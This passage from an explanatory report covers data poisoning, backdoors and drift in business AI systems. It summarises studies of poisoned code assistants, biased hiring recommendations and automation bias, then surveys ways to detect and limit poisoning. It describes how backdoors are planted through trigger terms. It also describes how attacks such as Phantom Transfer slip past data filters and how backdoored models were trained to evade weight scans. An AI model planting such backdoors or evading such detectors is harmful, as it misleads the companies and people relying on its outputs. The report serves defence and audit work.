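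The researchers then gave three programming tasks to 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten developers had an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten had an autocomplete tool, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. The model suggested insecure code when a request contained a trigger term that the tasks naturally called for, such as "sql query". The developers did not know that the model was poisoned.

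The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a website. The table shows how many developers handed in code with each weakness. The numbers in brackets count the developers who got the weakness from a poisoned suggestion.

| Weakness | Code-writing assistant | Autocomplete | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
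| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database query open to attack | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to attack | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Developers with the code-writing assistant did much worse than developers without a tool on encryption and the system command. They did no worse on the database query, where nine out of ten developers without a tool made the mistake.

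Groups of ten are too small to give precise results. If the assistant had no effect, a gap as large as seven versus two would still occur about 7% of the time. The differences were statistically significant when Oh and colleagues combined all the tasks, but their test treated several results from the same developer as independent.

The experiment also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it cannot separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using any assistant. Ordinary assistants also write insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable. They also cite two experiments with ordinary tools that reached different conclusions. In one, participants wrote significantly less secure code with an AI tool. In the other, students made serious security mistakes no more often with a tool than without one.

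Later studies suggest that security is already poor with ordinary assistants. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition, even though they knew the researchers would assess security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which observed 15 software engineers at work, concludes that assistants leave out security measures unless the user asks for them. Comparing a poisoned assistant with no tool may therefore overstate the risk that poisoning adds.

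The poisoned suggestions got through because of how the developers worked. Most users of the code-writing assistant typed a short description, skimmed the result and handed it in if it ran correctly. Insecure code usually runs correctly, so this check could not expose the problem. Many in the autocomplete group started from examples they found on the web. When they pasted in a complete example, the tool made no suggestion. One of them had already chosen a secure encryption method, but then accepted the tool's insecure method while trying to fix an unrelated error.

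Security specialists were not clearly better at resisting the attack. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key. Most specialists knew about the kinds of weakness involved but said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

### Biased recommendations between equal candidates

Developers could in principle have found the faults by reading the code, but *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which no single recommendation contained a visible mistake. The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates within four minutes. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers made sure that all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who chose three of the four suitable candidates had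 to choose more people from one group than the other.

Participants made the first choice without help and three more with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The table gives the results for eight well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
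| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly and slightly resisted a severe one. The researchers had based the size of the moderate bias on tests of real language models. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were far less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the AI system recommended only non-white candidates.

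The participants had no evidence that any particular recommendation was wrong, so this is not quite automation bias. Four of the candidates were equally good, which made the AI system's recommendation a reasonable tie-breaker. The harm appears only across many decisions, which no participant could see. The experiment shows that human approval does little to remove a bias when the options are close. It does not show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate, and Wilson and colleagues discarded the trials in which someone picked the unsuitable one.

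Suppliers are often about equally good, too. If Alder and Birch both deliver sound valves on time, a buyer has little reason to question a score that puts one of them five points ahead. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would do better to lower Alder's score slightly in every comparison than to make Alder look like a terrible choice.

### The effort of correcting a mistake

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI system. Participants were asked whether the figure was correct and could check it against the table. The researchers measured performance on seven of the tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

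To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and there was no effect in a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants.

The balance between missed mistakes and needless corrections could differ in a company. More than half of the figures in the measured part of the experiment were wrong, whereas most supplier scores are probably sound. Needless corrections would then make up a larger share of all corrections, but a single missed mistake might cost the company more than many needless corrections. In the distributor's purchasing system, a buyer can approve a draft order with one click, but a buyer who rejects it may have to look up the delivery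 history, choose another supplier and write a new order.

The kind of mistake affected detection much more than the extra typing did. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the mistake meant applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A buyer would probably also spot a swapped date more easily than an outdated judgement about large stocks.

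Beck and colleagues also varied the first three figures, making them either all correct or all wrong. People who had seen three wrong figures were no better at judging the remaining seven. The chance of a bonus didn't improve accuracy either, though it was only 75 pence for the top tenth of participants. People who were sceptical of AI when the researchers measured their attitudes a week earlier caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

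Every participant saw the AI system's figures, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them. The participants were not accountants or analysts, though some of the tables required specialist knowledge.

### Experts who formed their own view first

To find out whether AI advice turns a right decision into a wrong one, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while viewing an AI system's estimates.

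The AI system improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without it adopted its wrong estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Counting reversals misses smaller shifts towards the advice. A common measure of such shifts is the weight of advice:

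weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved an average of 54% of the way. They analysed their own experiment with a related statistical model and found that the AI system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

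In the distributor's case, the exact weight the buyer gives the AI's score can matter. The buyer's own score for Alder is 83, the screen shows 71, and Birch is at 76. A weight of 0.3 on the screen's score would leave Alder at 79.4, enough to win the order. At 0.54, Alder would still win, with 76.5. Birch would win only if the weight were above 7/12, or about 0.58, so advice can influence a buyer a good deal without changing the decision.

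This calculation assumes that the buyer already has a score for Alder in mind. A buyer clearing forty drafts probably does not, and would start from the 71 on the screen. The 7% found among pathologists should not be used as an estimate for purchasing, because it depends on how often the expert was right without the AI system and how often the system was wrong, and it leaves out decisions on which people never had a view of their own.

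More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI system, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. This differs from the results for security specialists and people with hiring experience. The reason may be that the pathologists were estimating something they had learned to judge by eye, whereas many of the security specialists were unfamiliar with good encryption practice. A buyer who has handled Alder's valves for ten years might therefore resist a false quality complaint better than one who knows purchasing in general.

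### How large is automation bias?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a large difference between two groups that did the same task: 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point and 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

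In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI system in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the general public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The choice of which rounds to count therefore roughly doubles the apparent size of the bias.

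Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would give about 50%, so the public had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people became much more familiar with AI in between.

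People switched almost as often on a human analyst's advice as on the AI system's (6.1% and 6.5% among the cadets). Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A vendor's assurances about testing might have a similar effect on a careful buyer.

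The opposite mistake is to reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed bad advice. The true rate is probably much lower, because the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and about four in nine of these should have included AI advice, or roughly 520 rounds across all cadets. The analysis covers 516, so it apparently did not exclude rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

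*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) provides better evidence of aversion. It tested whether people use AI advice less when they care how they look to others. Participants knew that the AI system was right 85% of the time. The group with such concerns followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. Their overall performance fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. A company that makes staff embarrassed to rely on AI could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

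Reviews of the field have not settled how readily people defer to AI. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Some found that users trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no such tendency. The findings conflicted even among studies in which specialists received one recommendation and could accept or reject it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflict to vague task descriptions, artificial settings and too little testing with the people who would use the systems. This explanation is plausible, but it does not yet predict how strongly a particular group of employees will be affected.

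### Explanations

The distributor's assistant gives a short justification with each score, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps a buyer spot a mistake. Ziadeh and Knoche report that explanations made users more confident in their conclusions in some studies, while the same explanations in a different system made users doubt them. Showing evidence against a recommendation led people to consider it for longer in some experiments but only added to their mental workload in others. Overloaded users may accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it.

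Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI system's recommendation was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found better results when designs prompted users to verify a recommendation independently.

Verification is especially important when the underlying data is false. An explanation based on Alder's swapped dates would accurately describe why the score is low and match the system's records. It would help the buyer only if it led someone to check something outside the system.

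### Which company decisions the experiments resemble

The coding experiment is closest to work in which staff accept a finished product whose faults do not show in normal use. Besides software, this could include a spreadsheet formula or contract clause drafted by an AI assistant. The hiring experiment resembles choices between several acceptable options, such as suppliers, job applicants or borrowers near a bank's cut-off, where even a small skew can decide the outcome.

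Checking an invoice total that an AI system has extracted is much like checking an emissions figure, because the right answer is on the page. Approving a supplier score is harder, because the buyer would have to open dozens of delivery records to work out what the score should be. Forecasts of demand or delivery times are more like the tumour estimates, provided the forecaster writes down a figure before seeing the AI system's. The aircraft task is closer to quick accept-or-reject decisions, such as reviewing a payment that software has flagged as suspicious.

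All of these experiments were short, and several contained far more wrong advice than most companies would tolerate. In everyday use, a buyer might see hundreds of sensible scores before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The experiments could therefore understate how often an experienced user would miss a rare fault. But employees have more at stake than online participants, and they can learn from the results of their decisions. This learning is limited, because a buyer who chooses Birch will find out if its valves leak but not whether Alder's would have been better.

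The aircraft task also covered only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form is failing to act because the system has raised no alarm. The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases could have led to such failures if staff had relied on it. In purchasing, an attacker might train a late-delivery alarm not to go off for one supplier, leaving the buyer with no recommendation to question.

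## How well poisoning and drift can be detected

Customers miss many plausible faults, so they need tests that work before anyone becomes suspicious. The faults a test can find depend mainly on what the tester can examine. Customers can usually examine their own data and the model's output, but only the provider can examine a closed model's weights.

### Tests of the data

A company can check whether its data has changed without knowing any correct answers. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) for this. It sorts records into categories and compares each category's share of the total at two times:

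PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the distributor sorts its deliveries by lead time:

| Lead time | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one week | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| One to two weeks | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over two weeks | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
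| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) of 0.1 triggers an alarm and 0.25 indicates a major change. The share of slow deliveries has grown by half, but the PSI is 0.063, still below the alarm threshold.

These limits are the same however many records are compared. With three categories and 40 deliveries in each period, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.1. In a large archive, however, a serious fault in a small part of the data can barely change the PSI. Suppose the swapped dates moved half of Alder's deliveries in each of the two faster categories into the slowest. Starting from the old shares in the table, the PSI would be about 0.7 for Alder alone, but about 0.0001 for the whole archive, of which Alder makes up 1%.

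The PSI also misses concept drift, because it measures only the inputs. If as many suppliers hold large stocks as before, the PSI for stock levels is zero, even if large stocks now predict different results. To detect this, the distributor has to compare scores with results, which arrive late. An order with an eight-week lead time provides no evidence about punctuality for two months, and a borrower may take years to default.

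Other tests measure how well filters find individual poisoned examples in a training file. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters, including methods that detect unusual text and a language model that rated each example's quality. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples. The best missed more than half of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers, so they had few unusual features for a filter to detect.

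In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get past filters. They told one model to write short answers to everyday prompts while secretly favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to questions about its favourites, while models trained on answers from an unbiased model almost never did.

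Two filters caught every example of a conventional attack, in which poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick", but flagged at most 6% of these files. One filter was a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the attack worked. The figure is low partly because the researchers had already used the same judge model to remove suspicious examples, which a real attacker could also do. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced mentions of the United Kingdom only from 50% to 44%, though it worked better against a version of the attack that promoted Stalin.

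In the main experiments, the biased model wrote every answer in the training file. The attack's strength depended on the share of answers that model wrote, whereas Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with a fixed number of documents. A contractor who added fifty of the biased model's answers to the distributor's 3,000 reviews would therefore probably achieve little. The risk is greater for a company that has one model write its whole training file.

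A tester who can also question the finished model has a better chance. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate eight fine-tuned models that concealed harmful behaviour and five harmless ones. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits that caught a harmful model, with the alarm set to allow 1% false alarms:

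| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% |
| All of these, plus further tools | 56.2% |

The additional tools let the auditor summarise the whole file, run code and adapt the standard test to a suspected attack. For example, the auditor could read a secret code in the training file and then ask a harmful question in that code.

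The 56.2% figure depends on allowing a 1% false-alarm rate, which is one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the auditor with all the tools caught only 6.2%. The attacks also aimed to make models comply with dangerous requests, which is easier to recognise than a slightly low supplier score. The method was intended for providers, but a customer that has kept its training file and can still query both models could run a similar audit.

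### Tests of the output

The simplest way to test a hosted model is to run the same set of cases through it before and after a suspected change. The distributor could choose old supplier files, have experienced buyers agree on the right decision for each, and count how often the model makes that decision.

A small test set misses changes that matter. The number of questions needed for each version is:

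n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The required n is about 434 for a fall from 95% to 90% and more than 8,000 for a fall from 95% to 94%.

This assumes a separate sample of questions for each version. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 7% of all the questions are answered correctly only by the old version, and 2% only by the new one, about 280 questions are enough. Using live results instead would be slow, because at 100 orders a month the distributor would need more than four months to collect 434, and would then have to wait for the last deliveries.

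Even without agreed answers, a company can detect some changes by counting how often two versions of a model disagree. Two versions that are each right 95% of the time on a choice between two suppliers can disagree on up to 10% of cases, if they err on different cases. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends reporting this rate after every update and inspecting the cases that changed. Its measure compares only the type of outcome, such as answering or passing the case to a person, so it would miss a switch from Alder to Birch. The distributor would have to compare the chosen supplier instead. It would also have to run the old version twice, since the same model can give different answers to the same case.

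Random tests are unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a backdoor affects one query in 10,000, 1,000 random queries have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 30,000 queries, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad answer. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that never appears in ordinary requests.

General benchmarks have the same weakness. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones. The two groups had nearly the same accuracy on three standard benchmarks. On a fourth, which tests truthfulness, the poisoned models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than the clean ones, so an auditor could not have known whether to look for a higher or lower score.

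Asking a model directly about its preferences detected the simpler version of Phantom Transfer. A judge found something odd about the poisoned models in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

#### Calibrating a drift test

In October 2026, Kaplan published a test for changes in model behaviour that includes a check of its false-positive rate. It has 30 questions on each of two kinds of behaviour, each question in six wordings, and 35 questions in a single wording on a third kind, compliance with harmful requests. Another model classifies the answers. Each tested model answers every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. For one kind of behaviour, the test wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 comparisons between these sets, which matches the expected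 rate of 5%. For the other two, it did so in 1 of 40 and 0 of 40.

With the 30-question sets, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and up to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving either figure takes four times as many questions. Adding wordings of the same question helps less, because the answers tend to be similar. A better judge would also help little, since the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variation.

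When the test finds no change, it gives a limit on how large a missed change could be. For one fine-tuned model, for example, Kaplan could say that any change in self-interested behaviour was probably within 3 points. Such a limit is more useful to a customer than a vendor's statement that tests found no difference. An overall score can hide a change. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of them had shifted. The distributor should therefore check groups such as overseas suppliers separately.

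Kaplan produced the changes by fine-tuning two small open models, so the test is still unproven on providers' updates. Readings from an unaltered model also differed by up to 3 points between rented servers. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot choose the server, so it should repeat its baseline measurement on several days. It should also test with the reasoning setting its staff use, because reasoning hid much of the change in one model.

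#### Looking for a poisoned task

Fixed tests check for faults the tester has thought of. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tried to find an unknown fault by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. They used the type of attack from PoisonForge, in which a model inserts the attacker's content whenever it does a particular task.

The method, also published in October 2026, has two stages. It first gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. In the second stage, each model writes 90 answers for each of the three tasks with the largest differences, and the method searches for words that appear repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. It reports poisoning if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers. One model, for example, used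 "Guatemala" in 87% of its poems.

The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. It did better on effective attacks, finding 45 of the 53 in which the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had picked up the phrase "make sure" from harmless training data. The first stage is needed to keep false alarms low. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

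Their method misses some kinds of poisoning. When they removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It missed two of three successful attacks that promoted the word "Birds", because the original model also wrote about birds. An attack that rotated among five names for the same thing also went undetected. For the distributor, the main problem is that a poisoned model could give Alder a lower number without using any new word.

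A customer can run the audit without the weights if the service offers both models and returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but many services do not return these probabilities. Access to the models' internal values did not help much. Comparing these values ranked the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 models, compared with 73 for the token probabilities. Adding a set of clean fine-tuned models for comparison raised this to all 108, but the same comparison also ranked the task first in clean models trained on it.

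### Tests of the weights

A tester with the model files can search for a trigger without guessing it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that works because backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The model may then write out some of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

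The scanner collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each one as a possible trigger. It checks whether the phrase makes the output unusually predictable and very different from normal. It also examines attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. In a backdoored model, the tokens in a trigger tend to influence one another strongly but have little effect on how the rest of the prompt is processed. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

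*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which differs each time, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

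Other researchers have found cases where the scanner fails. Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 models with a poisoned task, and it flagged none because these attacks have no trigger phrase. It also missed two of the four backdoors that had a trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

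In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with those from about five clean fine-tuned models, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

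The scan's top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could evade it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the measured signal low, and the scan missed the trigger in all eight, while the backdoors still worked every time. The results also may not carry over to large models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

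Measuring a model's internal activity can also reveal drift, but it is hard to tell from these measurements whether a change is harmful. Kaplan measured a pattern of activity associated with seeking power. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted this pattern without making the model behave worse, and the shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice.

Only the provider of a closed hosted model can run these scans on it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the company's scanner does not work on models that users can reach only through a programming interface. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can scan it, but a customer of a closed model must trust the provider about the result and which version it scanned. A clean result would not prove that a model is safe, because some backdoors are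 provably undetectable.

### Tracing a false answer in a document store

When the false information is in a document store, an investigator can look for the passage that changed the answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method called TRACE that looks for such passages before the model answers.

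TRACE calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages pushes the model towards beginning an answer with "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the most influential words from each passage and looks among them for phrases that recur in several passages. For each phrase, it checks whether the same words in different passages push the model towards that phrase, and raises an alarm if they do. The phrase is often the attacker's false answer, which leads the investigator to the passages that contain it.

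Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models and three collections of questions. A sensitive setting caught over 90% of attacks in nearly all cases. In a closer analysis of three of the models, a balanced setting caught 88% of attacks but raised false alarms on 13% of questions with no poisoned passages. At that setting, if one question in 1,000 were under attack, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

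The method cannot distinguish a coordinated lie from a well-documented fact. When at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The method might therefore flag three inspection reports that correctly describe a fault in Alder's valves.

The test also suited TRACE because it followed PoisonedRAG's standard setup, in which poisoned passages can fill the whole context. TRACE's balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in at least four passages, so a single forged letter would normally go undetected. TRACE also needs gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights, so a customer cannot run it on a closed model.

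An older method, RAGForensics, starts from an answer that a user already considers wrong and has a language model look for the passages that support it. In Chen and colleagues' version, it detected between 85% and 99% of attacks. It usually detected fewer than TRACE and took longer. It may still suit the distributor better, because it works through ordinary prompts and an investigation normally begins with a suspicious answer.

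### Telling the causes apart

If Alder scores 71 instead of 83, the four possible causes would leave different traces:

| Check | Forged letter | Swapped dates | Outdated judgement | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's past scores | Fall after the letter arrives | Fall after the migration | Low for a long time | Fall after the update |
| Last month's request, sent again | Old score | Old score | Same low score | New, lower score |
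| Records compared with outside sources | Customer denies writing the letter | Paper notes show other dates | Records are correct | Records are correct |
| Suppliers affected | Alder | Suppliers whose records moved | Suppliers with large stocks | Possibly all |

The investigator should first resend last month's request about 20 times, with the same retrieved passages and settings, and compare the average score with scores saved earlier. Scores can vary by chance, but if they typically vary by 4 points, the average of 20 scores is accurate to within about 2 points, which is enough to recognise a 12-point fall. A lower average suggests that the model or the software around it has changed, because the request contains the same records. Log-probability tracking may confirm that the model changed.

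If the old request still gets the old score, the investigator can replace its passages with this month's, one at a time. If the score drops when the investigator puts in the complaint about cracked valves, the investigator knows which passage lowered the score, but not whether the complaint is genuine.

The pattern of errors in false records can help distinguish an attack from a mistake. For example, software that swaps the day and month can only change dates up to the 12th, because there is no 13th month. If every delivery from the 13th onwards has the right date, a software fault is much more likely than forgery. False records that concern one supplier and benefit its rival are more suspicious, but a clerk could also have filed a genuine complaint under the wrong supplier. Testing the model cannot establish intent, so the investigator needs to find out who added the record and why.

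With concept drift, Alder's score may not have fallen at all. The model might have given Alder 71 for two years while the score Alder deserved rose. The investigator should compare the model's scores with recent results for all suppliers that hold large stocks. If the model underrates most of them, its scoring is probably out of date. To check for data drift, the investigator should compare Alder's figures with those in the training file. A lead time of eight weeks would stand out if no old review contained one longer than two weeks.

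A poisoned fine-tuning file is harder to recognise, because it too could have kept Alder's score low from the start. The investigator could replace Alder's name with an invented one throughout the request. If the score rises, the model has learned something about the name, though perhaps from fair criticism in old reviews. The investigator could then check whether one contractor scored Alder lower than other reviewers did on similar evidence. Fine-tuning a new model without that contractor's reviews would be a stronger test, but OpenAI's customers can do this only until OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. If the file contains a backdoor, changing the name may not affect the score, and the investigator would have to delete phrases from an affected request until the score returns to normal.

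Several causes can also act at once. Suppose last month's request scored 83 and today's scores 71. If last month's request scores 78 when resent today, and today's request also scores 78 once its swapped dates are corrected, then the new model version accounts for 5 of the 12 points lost and the swapped dates for 7.

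## Measures that limit the damage, and the evidence for them

Security agencies, regulators and researchers recommend many measures against poisoning and drift, but they have tested only a few. Real cases support some others, either because the measure limited the harm or because its absence allowed it. The rest have neither kind of evidence but may still be good advice. For example, a company does not need an experiment to know that fewer people should be able to edit its records.

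### Keeping false records out

The broadest official advice on data comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies in the United States, New Zealand and the UK. Their joint document covers the data supply chain, deliberate tampering and data drift, so it suits a company that does not yet know why its scores are wrong.

The agencies recommend recording where each piece of data came from and who changed it, in a ledger that people can add to but not alter. They also recommend hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one digit changes the code. The distributor could calculate the hash of its 3,000 reviews when an experienced buyer approves them, and again just before the upload. If the codes differ, someone has altered the file. A signature also identifies the person who approved each version.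 If a database fails this check, the agencies advise stopping the training run and auditing the data.

These checks reveal later changes to a record, but not whether it was false from the start. They would expose a contractor who lowered Alder's scores after the buyer's approval, but not one who did so before. The forged letter about cracked valves would get a valid hash when the clerk filed it. Records of origin are more useful once someone has found a problem. If the distributor catches a contractor falsifying ten reviews, it can use the records to find and remove everything else that contractor scored. Such records are recommended for preventing poisoning, but nobody appears to have measured how much they prevent in companies.

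The agencies suggest that customers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. However, a supplier could honestly certify a model containing a backdoor that the supplier had never noticed.

Two cases support restricting who can add data and reviewing additions before a model learns from them. NIST describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter into letting through their later messages. Both systems kept learning from material that anyone could send. A delay before training would have given reviewers a chance to catch the bad messages, though they might have missed them. The distributor could put letters from outsiders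 in a folder that its assistant cannot read until an employee has phoned the supposed sender.

Review is especially important for a company that retrains its model to keep up with drift, as the joint guidance recommends, because attackers can use the retraining to poison the model. NIST gives an example from industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings because normal readings change over time. An attacker who corrupts the sensors during retraining can train the detector to classify an attack as normal.

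Software can do only part of the review. NIST describes one method that checks whether adding an example lowers the model's accuracy and, if so, leaves the example out. This might catch scrambled records, but ten forged reviews of one supplier could leave overall accuracy unchanged. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and falls back on access controls, data checks and records of origin. It also notes that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, so success there is weak evidence that they would work on supplier reviews.

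Later experiments conflict with the agencies' suggestion, in their joint guidance, to add sound training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly changed how many poisoned examples it took to create a backdoor, though it may help against scattered mistakes.

Expiry dates for documents worked with the larger models when Ahmed and colleagues tested them directly, but they don't stop a forger, who can put any date on a document. In experiments, retrieval designs that compare more passages have resisted false documents better, but they take longer.

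The agencies also say that slow changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be hostile. But their own first example of a cause of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would produce an abrupt change, as did the software migration that swapped Alder's dates. An attacker could also work slowly, lowering Alder's score by a point every month. An abrupt change is therefore a good reason to investigate quickly, but only weak evidence of an attack.

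### Testing an update before using it

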